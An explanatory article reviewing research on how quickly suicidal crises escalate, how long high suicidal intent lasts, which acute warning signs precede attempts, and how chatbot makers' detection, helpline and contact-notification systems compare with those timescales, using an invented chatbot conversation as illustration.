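# How fast suicidal crises escalate in chatbot conversations, and what timely intervention would require

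## What is a suicidal crisis, and what happens when someone tells a chatbot about one?

A suicidal crisis is a period in which thoughts of suicide become so strong that a person may act on them. People have long confided such crises to relatives, doctors and crisis-line counsellors, and many now also describe them to chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that converse in everyday language. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how these systems handle high-risk mental health conversations, lists suicidal thoughts and self-harm among the concerns people bring to them. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have built software to detect such messages, and in some cases a company will alert another person. Whether help arrives in time depends on how quickly the crisis escalates and how quickly each part of that response works.

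Anyone in the United States who is having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. In the United Kingdom, Samaritans run a helpline.

### From a thought to an attempt

NIMH, the US National Institute of Mental Health, defines suicidal ideation as thinking about, considering or planning suicide. That covers everything from a passing wish not to wake up to a detailed plan for tonight, so clinicians divide it further. One common tool is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, whose levels appear in CHOP's *Suicide Risk Assessment and Care Planning*, a clinical guide from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The main terms, several of them from that scale, are these:

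- Passive suicidal ideation: a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up, without thoughts of killing oneself.
- Active suicidal ideation: thoughts of killing oneself. At the mildest level the person has no method, plan or intent in mind.
- Suicidal desire: how much a person wants to die at a given moment.
- Suicidal intent: how far the person means to act on that desire.
- Plan: details of how to do it, partly or fully worked out.
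- Suicide attempt: a potentially self-injurious act by someone who has at least some wish to die as a result. It counts as an attempt even if it causes no injury.

The scale also includes two categories for events just short of an attempt. In an interrupted attempt, someone or something else stops the person, and in an aborted attempt, the person begins to take steps but then stops on their own.

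Someone can want to die very much without intending to act, so the Columbia scale ranks active suicidal thoughts without intent below active thoughts with it. In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues measured desire and intent separately. Several times a day, they asked adults with recent suicidal thoughts how much they wanted to kill themselves and to what extent they were actually going to, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

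Most people who think about suicide do not attempt it. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for substance abuse and mental health services, estimated from a national survey of more than 60,000 people that 13.9 million adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025. An estimated 4.9 million made a plan and 2.3 million attempted suicide, or about one adult for every six who had serious thoughts. The gap was narrower among those aged 12 to 17, of whom 2.6 million had serious thoughts and 738,000 made an attempt. These figures are based on people's own reports about a single year, so they leave out anyone who died and anyone whose attempt came later. Clinical research supports the same conclusion, however. Suicidal thoughts lead to no suicidal behaviour in the vast majority of people who have them, according to Teismann, Britton and Forkmann (2024), in *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*.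 A company that treated every mention of suicide as an emergency would therefore mostly raise alarms about people who were not about to attempt it.

Some people go through the stages described above in order of severity. *From hopeless thoughts to suicidal attempt*, a study of adolescents, fitted a statistical model to this sequence. Hopeless thoughts raised the likelihood of a wish to be dead, which raised the likelihood of thoughts of taking one's life, then of planning, then of an attempt. But the model also included a direct path from the wish to be dead to an attempt, with no planning in between.

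Suicidal behaviour often occurred without a reported plan in *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients* (Bryan, Allen and colleagues, 2023), which followed adults from US military clinics for a year. Of the 2,744 patients recruited, 52 later reported an actual, interrupted or aborted attempt. Twenty of the 52 described thoughts, then a plan, then the behaviour. Another 23 had thoughts but never made a plan, and nine reported neither beforehand. The numbers are small, about a third of the original patients had no follow-up data, and the dates relied on patients' memories. Still, an alert system that waited for signs of a plan would have missed more than half of this group. If the nine accounts are accurate, those people had no earlier suicidal thoughts for a person or software to detect.

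For people who do deliberate first, Teismann and colleagues divide the crisis into phases. In the uncertainty phase, a person weighs reasons for dying against reasons for living. A transition phase begins when the person decides to attempt suicide, and the danger is then imminent. The attempt itself is the action phase. Ambivalence, or wanting to die and to live at the same time, can persist throughout. In one survey they cite, 94% of suicidal people said they had at some time debated with themselves whether to live or die. In another study, half of those who had attempted suicide said they were still ambivalent during the attempt.

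A crisis can end even after the person has decided on suicide, and something as small as a phone ringing or a passer-by starting to talk may end it. Teismann and colleagues offer this model as provisional, because there are few good studies of ambivalence and most knowledge of these last phases comes from survivors. If they are right, help that comes late in a crisis may still be worth sending.

### One invented night, and three ways to time it

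The following conversation, including its times, is invented for illustration. Joanne, 26, opens a chatbot at 11:40 on a Sunday night and asks for help with a message to a former partner. At 11:52 she writes that it would be easier not to be here any more, which could refer to leaving her flat, leaving the city or dying. At 12:10 she writes that she has been thinking about killing herself. At 12:25 she writes that she has decided to do it tonight. She sends her last message at 12:31, and her silence afterwards doesn't show whether she is asleep, on the phone to her sister or in danger.

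Joanne's message at 11:52 is the alert point, the first message that ambiguously suggests a crisis. Her message at 12:10 is the confirm point, where the kind of crisis becomes explicit. Software might flag the conversation at either point, later, or not at all. The detection delay is the number of minutes or messages between the alert point and the flag.

"How fast" can mean three things. One is the length of the suicidal process, which is the time from the first thought of suicide in the current crisis to the attempt. If Joanne has had such thoughts since a break-up three weeks ago, the process is three weeks old and the conversation covers only the last hour of it.

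The decision interval is the time between deciding to attempt suicide and the attempt. Joanne's may have begun at 12:25, or earlier, because people do not always write down a decision when they make it.

Researchers can also measure how long a state of high intent lasts, which in Joanne's case is how long she would go on meaning to act if nothing stopped her. They can study this in people who never make an attempt by asking them repeatedly how they feel, as Coppersmith and colleagues did. By contrast, the suicidal process and the decision interval both end in an attempt, so most of what is known about them comes from survivors looking back.

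These measures need not rise and fall together. *Correlates of Process of Suicide Attempt and Perception of Its Prevention* treats the time since the first death wish, the length of preoccupation and the time from decision to attempt as separate quantities. In that study, having a psychiatric diagnosis correlated negatively with the time since the first death wish and positively with the time from decision to attempt. A person can think about suicide for weeks and then act very soon after deciding. A long suicidal process leaves time for treatment, but when an attempt quickly follows the decision, only help already within reach can arrive in time. If high intent passes quickly, a helper may need only to keep the person safe until it does, though it can return.

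### From the message to a human being

Software first has to recognise the crisis. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen. It flags moments when a user might benefit from support, but it also flags fiction about suicide, so a flag alone does not mean the user is in danger. The chatbot's main model may also recognise the crisis, because developers train it to respond to distress. A crisis is harder for either model to recognise when no single message is explicit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says the signals can be subtle and spread across a conversation, as Joanne's are until 12:10.

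The chatbot replies within seconds, as it does to any other message. Anthropic shapes these replies through training that rewards appropriate answers and through standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets similar aims for ChatGPT: to avoid helping with a harmful act, calm the situation and guide the person towards real-world support.

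A model can recognise a suicidal crisis and still leave out help in its reply. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations, using user messages written by clinicians, who also set criteria for a good answer to each. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted for connecting the person with help. The strongest model did so in 15.9% of the conversations where it recognised the crisis. This standard is strict because a single omission counts as a failure. Most of the replies that fell short still offered some way to reach a person, but 18% of those conversations ended with a reply that offered none.

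The software can put a helpline on the screen at the same moment. When Anthropic's classifier flags a conversation, a banner shows ways to call or chat with a trained person, using a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. ChatGPT also displays local crisis resources. Showing the number takes seconds, but Joanne will reach a counsellor only if she decides to call or write and somebody answers.

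Under Anthropic's published protocol for suicide and self-harm, an automated flag in a conversation with Claude leads to the banner, and the automatic response ends there. The protocol includes no routine human review of automated flags and no notice to a friend or relative. The company has internal procedures for concerns that reach it by other routes, such as reports from users.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If monitoring software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT displays a message that OpenAI may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation. If they judge it serious, the contact receives a brief notice by email, by text message or in the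 app. The notice gives the general reason for concern but does not include the conversation.

ChatGPT has a separate system for teenagers that can alert a parent. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a teenager and a parent or guardian can link their accounts, and either can undo the link. If software detects a possible crisis, trained reviewers look for signs of acute distress, and OpenAI notifies the parent if they find any. When OpenAI introduced these alerts in September 2025, it accepted that some would be false alarms and judged that better than staying silent. It also warns parents that the controls do not provide real-time monitoring and that the notifications do not replace emergency services.

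A notice helps only if its recipient acts on it. Suppose Joanne named her sister as her trusted contact months ago. OpenAI tells trusted contacts that a notification is meant to encourage a check-in. Her sister has to see the message, understand it and reach Joanne, but after midnight on a Sunday she may well be asleep. If Joanne never named anyone, or her sister let the invitation expire, OpenAI has no trusted contact to notify.

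The route to emergency services is the least settled. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. A month later it was still working out when to contact police or other emergency services about a teenager. In its April 2026 statement on community safety, OpenAI committed to notifying law enforcement of an imminent and credible risk to other people. For the most serious self-harm cases, it said ChatGPT would direct the user to seek emergency help. An ambulance would therefore probably come for Joanne only if she, her sister or a crisis-line counsellor called for one. Crisis workers use the term active rescue for sending emergency services to a person at imminent risk, with or without that person's consent.

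Detection, the reply and the helpline banner are automated and fast, while every later step waits for somebody to read, decide, answer or travel. The intervention window is the time available for all of these steps, from the first sign that others could detect to the attempt. Based on the conversation alone, Joanne's window opened at 11:52. Nobody can know in advance when it will close, or whether she will attempt suicide at all. The central question is which of these steps can finish before a person makes an attempt.

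## How long is it from the first suicidal thought to an attempt?

Answers range from a few minutes to many years, largely because researchers measure from different starting points. People who survive an attempt often describe a final crisis in which less than an hour passed between the first thought of suicide and the act. Many of them had thought about suicide, and sometimes planned it, long before that day.

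### The final crisis

Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 people who came to a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, after a suicide attempt. The same interviewer saw all of them within three days of the attempt. Nearly half said the suicidal process, which the researchers counted from the first current and persisting thoughts of suicide, had lasted ten minutes or less. Three-quarters said the decision interval had lasted ten minutes or less.

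Measuring only from the start of "current and persisting" thoughts can make the interval much shorter. Joanne, the invented chatbot user, may have first thought of suicide three weeks ago, but if the thoughts faded and came back on Sunday evening, the interval starts on Sunday evening.

Researchers in other countries have asked similar questions. Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues timed the suicidal process in about 320 people in India (*Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*). Cáceda, Carbajal and colleagues asked 57 people how long they had contemplated suicide before a recent attempt, and how long they took to act once they had decided (*Slower perception of time in depressed and suicidal patients*, 2020). ScienceBlog's *Attempted suicide often a snap decision fuelled by drugs, alcohol* reports results from an Australian study by Wyder. Means Matter's *When?*, a page on a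 Harvard website, has figures from Simon and colleagues' 2001 study of people who had nearly died. Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues had the largest sample, drawn from 12 years of Japanese emergency department records, but they measured time in days (*The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*, 2015).

| Study | Where the clock starts | Time until the attempt |
|---|---|---|
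| Deisenhammer and colleagues, 82 people | First current thought | 47.6%: 10 minutes or less |
| Deisenhammer and colleagues, same people | Decision | 74.4%: 10 minutes or less |
| Kattimani and colleagues, about 320 people | Start of the suicidal process | Median 30 minutes; the middle half of answers ran from 5 to 120 minutes |
| Wyder, in ScienceBlog | Start of thinking about the attempt | 51%: 10 minutes or less; another 16%: under half an hour |
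| Cáceda and colleagues, 57 people | Decision | About 40%: under 5 minutes |
| Simon and colleagues, in Means Matter | Decision | 24%: under 5 minutes; another 47%: an hour or less |
| Otsuka and colleagues, 2,274 people | Start of suicidal ideation | 59.7%: same day; 21.6%: 2 to 7 days; 18.6%: more than 7 days |

Cáceda and colleagues found that the times people reported fell into two clusters. According to ScienceAlert, most people had taken either less than five minutes or more than three hours to act on their decision, and the time they spent contemplating suicide split in the same way. Deisenhammer and colleagues also found a second, smaller peak among patients who had been thinking about suicide for at least a day. A median of 30 minutes, like the one from India, may therefore describe few people. Help that takes an hour to arrive would come too late for everyone in the fast cluster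 but could still reach most people in the slow one.

Alcohol use seems to be associated with faster suicidal crises. In Wyder's study, 29% of participants had harmed themselves while under the influence of alcohol, and 93% of those said they had thought about it for less than ten minutes. Among the patients in India, the quarter whose suicidal process lasted more than two hours were less often intoxicated than the rest, and were more likely to have a mood disorder and to have seen a health professional recently.

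Newer publications repeat these findings more than they test them. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* (Beezhold, Porter and colleagues, 2025) concludes that very many people act within minutes of deciding to, which often makes timely intervention impossible. The review relies on five studies published between 1980 and 2021, including those of Deisenhammer and Simon, so it is not independent confirmation. *Association between the onset timing of suicidal ideation and the means* (Ito, Fukumoto and Otsuka, 2025) reports that 58.6% of 273 patients with schizophrenia first had suicidal thoughts on the day of their attempt. The larger Japanese study found almost exactly the same proportion, but the two teams drew on the same hospital in overlapping years and probably counted some of the same people.

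### What came before

A person whose suicidal process lasts ten minutes may have thought of suicide before. Of the 39 Innsbruck patients who reported a process of ten minutes or less, 27 had already attempted suicide at least once. The reported time began with that day's suicidal thoughts, so it excluded anything they had thought or planned in an earlier crisis.

Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *The forever decision*, interviewed 27 Dutch adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and asked when they had first had suicidal thoughts. The median age was 15, and participants were 33 on average at the interview. Most had spent years considering how they might attempt suicide, with a median of six. Continuous suicidal thoughts began a median of two months before the attempt. About a quarter of the participants went from thoughts to attempt within a week, and two did so within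 30 minutes.

In 2017, Millner and colleagues put similar questions to 30 psychiatric inpatients who had attempted suicide in the previous two weeks. According to Heesen and colleagues' summary of that study, the inpatients had also first thought of suicide and a possible method years before the attempt, but their continuous thoughts began only two weeks before it. Most of the Dutch participants had volunteered after an appeal on social media, and 23 of the 27 had made more than one attempt, so they may have had unusually long histories of suicidal thoughts.

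Even people with such histories take many of the steps toward an attempt shortly before it. *Clarifying the Pathway to Suicide*, a Harvard doctoral dissertation (Millner, 2015), examined the steps people take between thinking about suicide and attempting it. Most steps fell within 12 hours of the attempt and the vast majority within two weeks, although their order and timing varied widely between people. Most of the preparation that someone else could notice would therefore happen in those last hours.

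### Which people, and which attempts

All these researchers started from an attempt and worked backwards, so they could not include the large majority of people with suicidal thoughts, whose thoughts pass without an attempt. The figures therefore measure only how much time there was in crises that did end in an attempt. A counsellor or a company that runs a chatbot cannot use them to estimate how long a person who has just mentioned suicide is likely to have.

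They also come mainly from hospitals, where the mix of patients affects the result. In the Japanese records, patients whose suicidal thoughts began on the day of the attempt were more often women, functioned better in daily life and had made less dangerous attempts. Doctors placed 9.5% of these same-day attempts in the more dangerous of two categories, compared with 24.8% of those where the thoughts had begun more than a week earlier. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Otsuka and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, including the method. Ito and colleagues found a similar gap among the patients with schizophrenia, where about 46% of the same-day group had used what doctors classed as severe means, compared with 66% of those whose thoughts had started earlier.

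In the Innsbruck interviews, Deisenhammer and colleagues also measured intent with the Beck Suicide Intent Scale, a set of questions about the circumstances of an attempt and what the person expected and wanted from it. Of the patients whose suicidal process had lasted more than ten minutes, 77% scored at or above the group's median, compared with 31% of those with a shorter process.

Fast crises can be serious, and a slow response can miss many dangerous attempts. Even in the fastest Innsbruck group, nearly a third had high intent. In Japan, the same-day group accounted for more of the dangerous attempts than the group with the longest-standing thoughts, 129 against 105, because it was much larger. Simon and colleagues studied only people who had come close to death, and 71% of them had acted within an hour of deciding.

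The time from first suicidal thought to attempt also varies with age. *Psychosocial Aspects of Deliberate Physical Suicide Attempts by Children and Adolescents*, a 2023 study, found that more than half of the children had acted spontaneously.

According to Danish research, one reason is that children have a different sense of time from adults and weigh only their present difficulties and the short-term consequences of their actions.

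### Memory, and the people who died

All of these intervals are estimates from memory. Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed people within three days of the attempt, but they acknowledge that people may still misremember it, or knowingly or unknowingly play it down or exaggerate it. The Dutch participants were recalling events from up to a year earlier.

A suicidal crisis may also distort people's sense of time. Cáceda and colleagues asked people to signal when a set number of seconds had passed. Those who had contemplated suicide for less than three hours before their attempt signalled too early, as if time were passing slowly for them. People with more severe suicidal thoughts also experienced time as slower, regardless of how depressed they were. If time also felt slow during the crisis, a period people remembered as ten minutes may have been shorter. But the tests took place after the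 attempt, so they can't show how large the error was. Real-time monitoring, in which people answer short phone surveys as their thoughts occur, avoids much of this problem.

Nobody can interview the people who died, which leaves a harder gap to fill. In the Japanese records, Otsuka and colleagues had to leave out 544 patients because nobody could establish when their suicidal thoughts had begun. Of those patients, 52 (9.6%) died, compared with 36 (1.6%) of the 2,274 whose timing was known. The study's main result therefore omits more than half of the deaths. Among the patients with known timing, 3.3% of those who had been thinking about suicide for more than a week died, compared with 1.2% of the same-day group. If the missing deaths followed that pattern, studies of survivors make fatal crises look faster than they are.

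Investigators can reconstruct some of the circumstances of a suicide, but rarely when the person decided to act. Means Matter cites US records in which a third of the young people who died by suicide had faced a crisis, such as an argument or a break-up, within the previous 24 hours. They may have decided suddenly or acted on a plan that was months old. *I didn't wake up in the morning* (Whiteside, Angerhofer and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 132 psychiatric patients who died within 30 days of an assessment for suicidal thoughts. Two-thirds had at first denied having any, and half of those who denied them died within 48 hours. Some may have hidden their thoughts, and others may have developed them only later.

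### Are most attempts impulsive?

Many researchers describe suicide attempts as impulsive because the intervals are short. Cáceda told an interviewer that a considerable number of people who attempt suicide do so impulsively. By contrast, *Suicide in Italy*, a 2025 forensic review, describes suicide as rarely sudden and as the end of a long, gradual process, though it cites only one source for this. In *Representing suicide*, an interview study, people described their attempts as something close to a project, with a long history and careful planning.

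Estimates of how many suicide attempts are impulsive differ partly because "impulsive" has several definitions. Bagge, Littlefield and Lee, in *Correlates of proximal premeditation among recently hospitalized suicide attempters*, applied several of them to the same 212 hospital patients. They classified 42% of the attempts as impulsive when the term meant little contemplation beforehand, and 85% when it meant a quick decision to act.

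The wording of a survey question has a similar effect. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* covered 263 people who had thought about suicide but had never acted on it. Asked a general question, two-thirds said they had never made a plan to kill themselves. But when asked about specific steps, 65% of that group said they had thought of a method and 29% said they had made some preparation.

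People who attempt suicide impulsively are not necessarily impulsive in general. In Innsbruck, patients with a fast suicidal process scored no higher on a standard impulsiveness questionnaire than those with a slow one. Millner compared people who had attempted suicide with people who had only thought about it, and found no form of impulsiveness that distinguished the two groups. He also found that the order of questions can distort measurements of impulsiveness. People who had attempted suicide rated themselves as more impulsive if they had just answered questions about suicide, but the difference disappeared when the impulsiveness questions came first.

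Anestis, Pennings and Williams challenge the impulsive account most directly in *Preliminary results from an examination of episodic planning in suicidal behavior*. They suspected that people plan in episodes, with long breaks between them, and that questions about the final hours miss the earlier planning. They asked 50 undergraduates with a history of suicidal behaviour about their most recent attempt. Students with stronger intent to die had planned more, and those with clear intent most often said they had planned for at least a year. Anestis and colleagues conclude that such attempts rarely, if ever, come without forethought.

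That is too strong a conclusion to draw from 50 students, and the most common answer was not necessarily given by a majority. But *Profile of risk factors associated with suicide attempts*, a study from Orissa in India, also found a link between intent and planning. In that study, 74% of people with an unequivocal intent to die had planned the attempt, compared with 39% of those who were ambivalent. This link is also consistent with the Innsbruck finding that intent was higher after a longer suicidal process.

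Long planning and a fast decision can occur in the same attempt. Some of the Dutch participants called their attempts impulsive but planned. One woman had long had a plan and decided to act on it an hour before the attempt, after a disappointing test result. She said she no longer had to think about it because she had already thought everything through, so the old plan was one reason the last stage was so short. Heesen and colleagues found that the decision was often abrupt and followed an upsetting event, such as an argument with a partner. Bagge and colleagues also found an association between recent negative events and quick decisions.

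A person can decide to attempt suicide without resolving their doubts. *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* (2026) describes interviews with 15 people who had attempted suicide. Twelve recalled making a sudden, spontaneous decision while they still had a wish to live. One said the doubts had gone quiet without being resolved.

*Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a community survey in Germany, asked about suicide plans over a lifetime. Among young people who had both thought about suicide and attempted it, 76.5% had made a plan. This is compatible with three-quarters of Innsbruck patients acting within ten minutes of deciding, because a person can have made a plan and still act soon after deciding. However, 8 of the 41 young people who had made an attempt reported neither earlier suicidal thoughts nor a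 plan. Like the nine patients in Bryan's study of US military clinics who reported no thoughts or plan beforehand, they suggest that some attempts follow almost no history of suicidal thoughts or planning.

So the evidence for a quick final decision is good, and the evidence that most attempts come out of nowhere is weak.

### Whom people tell

Most of the Innsbruck patients were alone when the idea of suicide came to them (83%) and when they decided on it (87%). But all but two said they could have contacted somebody during the suicidal process, and 63 of the 82 did have contact with someone, mostly by telephone and mostly with a partner, relative or friend. Of the 39 patients whose process lasted ten minutes or less, 29 had been in touch with someone, almost as high a proportion as in the slower group.

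Far fewer told that person what was happening. Sixteen patients stated their wish to die, a quarter of those who had any contact and a fifth of the whole sample. The study also reports that 25 patients felt they had given at least some kind of hint. The two groups may overlap, so at least 41 of the 82 patients gave no signal that they could recall. A hint that seemed clear to the patient may also have meant little to the other person.

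These figures probably understate the value of telling someone. Deisenhammer and colleagues point out that the study left out people whose disclosure brought help in time to prevent an attempt. The interviews also date from 2004 and 2005, long before people could confide in a chatbot, and some people may write to a chatbot what they would not say to a partner.

Over a longer period, more people disclose suicidal thoughts. Whiteside and colleagues cite studies in which 30% to 60% of people did so before an attempt, and a pooled analysis of many studies in which about half of those who died had done so. People in slower crises seem more likely to tell someone. In Japan, half of the patients who had been thinking about suicide for more than a week had consulted someone before the attempt, compared with 31% of the same-day group. Any system that depends on disclosure will therefore tend to miss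 the people who have the least time before an attempt.

Whiteside and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no suicidal thoughts on a US health provider's routine questionnaire. Twenty-four said they had not woken up on the day of the attempt with a plan or intention to die. Eighteen decided and acted in less than 15 minutes. Four had told friends or family about suicidal thoughts, but none had told anyone they intended to attempt suicide. Because the researchers selected people who had denied suicidal thoughts, the interviews describe what such crises are like but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

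People's reasons for not telling anyone changed as the crisis developed. In the weeks before the attempt, some had vague, passing thoughts that seemed too minor to mention, some expected that nobody would care, and others had no suicidal thoughts. They described the last minutes, often after an argument, as a time of panic and a focus so narrow that asking for help did not occur to them. To help someone in that state, a listener would probably have to be talking with them already and ask about suicidal thoughts.

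## How quickly does suicidal intent rise and fall, and what warns of it?

Strong suicidal intent tends to last between one and three hours and can return, judging by surveys that people with suicidal thoughts answered many times a day. In the hours before an attempt, some people argue with someone close to them, drink alcohol or talk about suicide. But in a study of 349 people who had attempted suicide, each such event or behaviour came before fewer than half of the attempts.

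### Surveys during the crisis

Interviews after an attempt can't show how often the same state of mind comes and goes without leading to one. Real-time monitoring, in which an app surveys people several times a day, partly fills this gap because it also records the crises that pass. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 such studies, concludes that suicidal thoughts vary substantially over time, but the studies are hard to compare because some asked a single yes-or-no question and others used long sets of ratings.

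Surveys sent every six hours will usually miss a crisis that lasts an hour, so Coppersmith and colleagues combined two schedules. They used Reddit and Craigslist to recruit 105 adults who had had active suicidal thoughts in the previous week. About two-thirds had attempted suicide before. For 42 days, an app sent them five regular surveys a day, at least 90 minutes apart. On four days a week, it also followed up to two completed surveys a day with a burst of six short ones, 10 minutes apart. Participants completed 20,255 surveys, rating their suicidal desire and intent from 0 to 10 each time.

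Even in this group, most people were not in crisis most of the time. Zero was the most common rating of suicidal desire for 56% of participants and of suicidal intent for 74%. Intent ratings of 8 or more, which the researchers counted as high-risk moments, made up 6% of all answers and came from 31 people.

Six of those 31 reported high-risk moments only during the bursts, so the regular surveys alone would have missed them. The paper describes this as identifying 19% more participants, but adding six to the 25 found by the regular surveys is a 24% increase. The bursts also roughly doubled the number of surveys, so some of the gain probably came from asking more often, regardless of spacing.

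### How long high intent lasts

Some participants had distinct episodes separated by long runs of zero ratings, so the researchers could time them directly. The median episode of raised desire lasted about two hours, and the median episode of raised intent lasted just over one hour. The middle half of the intent episodes lasted from about 13 minutes to 2.7 hours.

Other participants' ratings rose and fell continually. When two surveys were less than 45 minutes apart, the second answer differed from the first 42% of the time for desire and 44% for intent. Many of those changes may have been small, since a move from 3 to 4 counted.

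Coppersmith and colleagues used two statistical models to estimate durations across the whole group. In the first, desire and intent each have a usual level, and they drift back to it after events push them away. The model estimates how fast each one returns and whether a rise in one tends to come before a rise in the other.

Intent quickly returned to its usual level. A person's current intent helped to predict their later intent for two to three hours, but not after that. For desire to die, the same was true for about 20 hours. Some trace of a rise in desire remained for that long, though desire didn't necessarily stay high. Someone whose intent has fallen may therefore still want to die more than usual, which is one reason to stay in touch with them after the worst seems to be over.

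A rise in desire also tended to come before a rise in intent, but a rise in intent did not predict a later rise in desire. The link from desire to intent was strongest after two to three hours, and Coppersmith and colleagues see that delay as a possible opportunity to intervene. But the delay is an average. If the desire of Joanne, the invented chatbot user, began to rise at 11:52, then under the model her intent would still be climbing at around two in the morning, yet she wrote that she had decided at 12:25.

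The second model sorts the ratings into levels (zero, low, moderate and severe) and estimates the chance of moving from one level to another. The researchers used those chances to calculate how long people stayed at each level on average. In an earlier version of the paper, severe meant a rating of 8 to 10 and moderate a rating of 4 to 7. The researchers ran the model on all the surveys, then separately on the widely spaced and the closely spaced ones.

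| Level | All surveys | Widely spaced surveys only | Closely spaced surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe desire | 2.8 hours | 9.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Severe intent | 2.9 hours | 9.3 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Moderate desire | 1.8 hours | 5.4 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Moderate intent | 1.1 hours | 3.8 hours | 0.5 hours |

The same people, answering the same questions, appear to have severe desire for 9.5 hours or for 1.4, depending on how often the app surveyed them. If someone answers 9 at noon and 9 again at four o'clock, with no survey in between, the model will tend to treat the afternoon as one severe state, even if the person's desire fell to 3 at two o'clock. More frequent surveys would detect that fall, but they also pick up noise. A person who answers 8, then 7, then 8 is counted as leaving the severe level and returning, although very little may have changed. Coppersmith and colleagues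 accept that measurement error may explain part of the difference. So 9.5 hours is probably too long, 1.4 may be too short, and "one to three hours" is best read as a rough range.

The evidence that intent is briefer than desire is also less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Intent was briefer in the timed episodes, in the spring-like model and at moderate levels in the table, but severe intent lasted as long as severe desire when all the surveys were included.

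The data are also weaker for nights, because the app sent surveys only during waking hours. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers also left out episodes that were still elevated at bedtime and over by the next day. Such a schedule is worst at measuring crises like Joanne's, which begins just before midnight.

### What changes in the last six hours

Real-time monitoring shows how suicidal intent rises and falls but rarely captures an attempt, so researchers still have to ask people afterwards what changed just before one. In *A controlled examination of acute warning signs for suicide attempts*, Bagge, Littlefield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 349 people at five US medical centres, on average just under four days after the attempt that had put them in hospital. The interviewers reconstructed the 48 hours before the attempt with each patient, hour by hour, then compared the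 six hours before the attempt with the same six hours a day earlier.

Each patient thus serves as their own comparison, which is called a case-crossover design. Age, diagnosis and childhood history are the same on both days, so they can't explain why the two days differed. Researchers use this design to study why someone attempted suicide today and not yesterday.

Nine signs still distinguished the two periods when the researchers analysed the signs together. Four were events or behaviours, and the table gives the share of patients who reported each one. The other five were feelings or thoughts, which patients rated from 0 to 5.

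| Warning sign | Six hours before the attempt | Same hours the day before | Odds ratio, sign alone | Odds ratio, all nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking or writing about suicide or death | 26.9% | 6.3% | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Putting affairs in order | 10.0% | 1.2% | 32.0 | 36.2 |
| Drinking alcohol | 24.6% | 11.5% | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Conflict, break-up or similar event | 39.0% | 14.9% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
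| Feeling scared | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Feeling hostile | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Feeling empty | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Feeling like a burden | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Seeing no reason to live | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

For an event or behaviour, the odds ratio for the sign alone is the number of patients who reported it only before the attempt divided by the number who reported it only on the day before. For talking or writing about suicide or death, that is 84 divided by 12, or 7. For feelings and thoughts, the ratio applies to each extra point on the scale. All the ratios except the one for putting affairs in order are smaller in the last column because the signs overlap. For example, someone who has just had an argument may also be drinking and feel hostile.

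Putting affairs in order, such as arranging for someone to look after relatives, stands out as a warning sign. But the estimate is very imprecise because only four patients had done so on the day before, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to nearly 350. Such preparation is a reason to act quickly, but its absence means little, since nine in ten patients made none in the final six hours.

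Conflict was the most common of the four events and behaviours, and a listener can learn about a conflict without anyone mentioning suicide. Problems at work, with money or with the law did not differ significantly between the two periods, nor did nightmares, flashbacks or cannabis use. Hopelessness and feeling trapped rose, but they added nothing once the researchers accounted for the other thoughts.

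Nearly three-quarters of the patients did not talk or write about suicide or death in those six hours. Software that reads conversations has more evidence of risk if it also recognises the other warning signs, but many people show those signs on days when they are in no danger.

A score based on all nine signs separated the two periods fairly well. Given one period of each kind, it would rank the hours before the attempt as riskier about 80% of the time. At the cut-off the researchers chose, the score flagged 69% of the periods before an attempt and wrongly flagged 23% of those from the day before. It would do much worse as an alarm for the public, because half the periods in this study ended in an attempt, and in ordinary life almost none do.

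A comparison with an ordinary week might have shown larger differences, because on the "safe" day everyone was within about 24 hours of an attempt and many already felt very low. Emptiness averaged 3.5 out of 5 that day, which left little room for it to rise. But patients knew the second day had ended in an attempt, and that may have led them to remember the hours before it as worse than they were.

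Six hours is also long compared with the intervals of minutes that many survivors describe. An argument five hours before the attempt counts the same as one five minutes before. Bagge and colleagues established which signs become more common on the day of an attempt, but not how long before the attempt each one appears.

Adolescents show some of the same signs. According to PECARN, a US research network for children's emergency medicine, researchers at 14 emergency departments enrolled 1,094 people aged 13 to 18 who had risk factors for suicide. They then studied 105 who later reported an attempt, comparing the 24 hours before it with an earlier period. In *24-Hour warning signs for adolescent suicide attempts*, both the adolescents and their parents reported more talk of suicide and more withdrawal from people and activities before the attempt. The adolescents also reported dwelling on suicide,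 self-hate, emotional pain, feeling like a burden and serious conflict with their parents. They reported less rage towards others than in the earlier period, but more anger and hostility in general. The parents' reports are evidence that other people can notice at least two of these signs, although both groups were reporting from memory.

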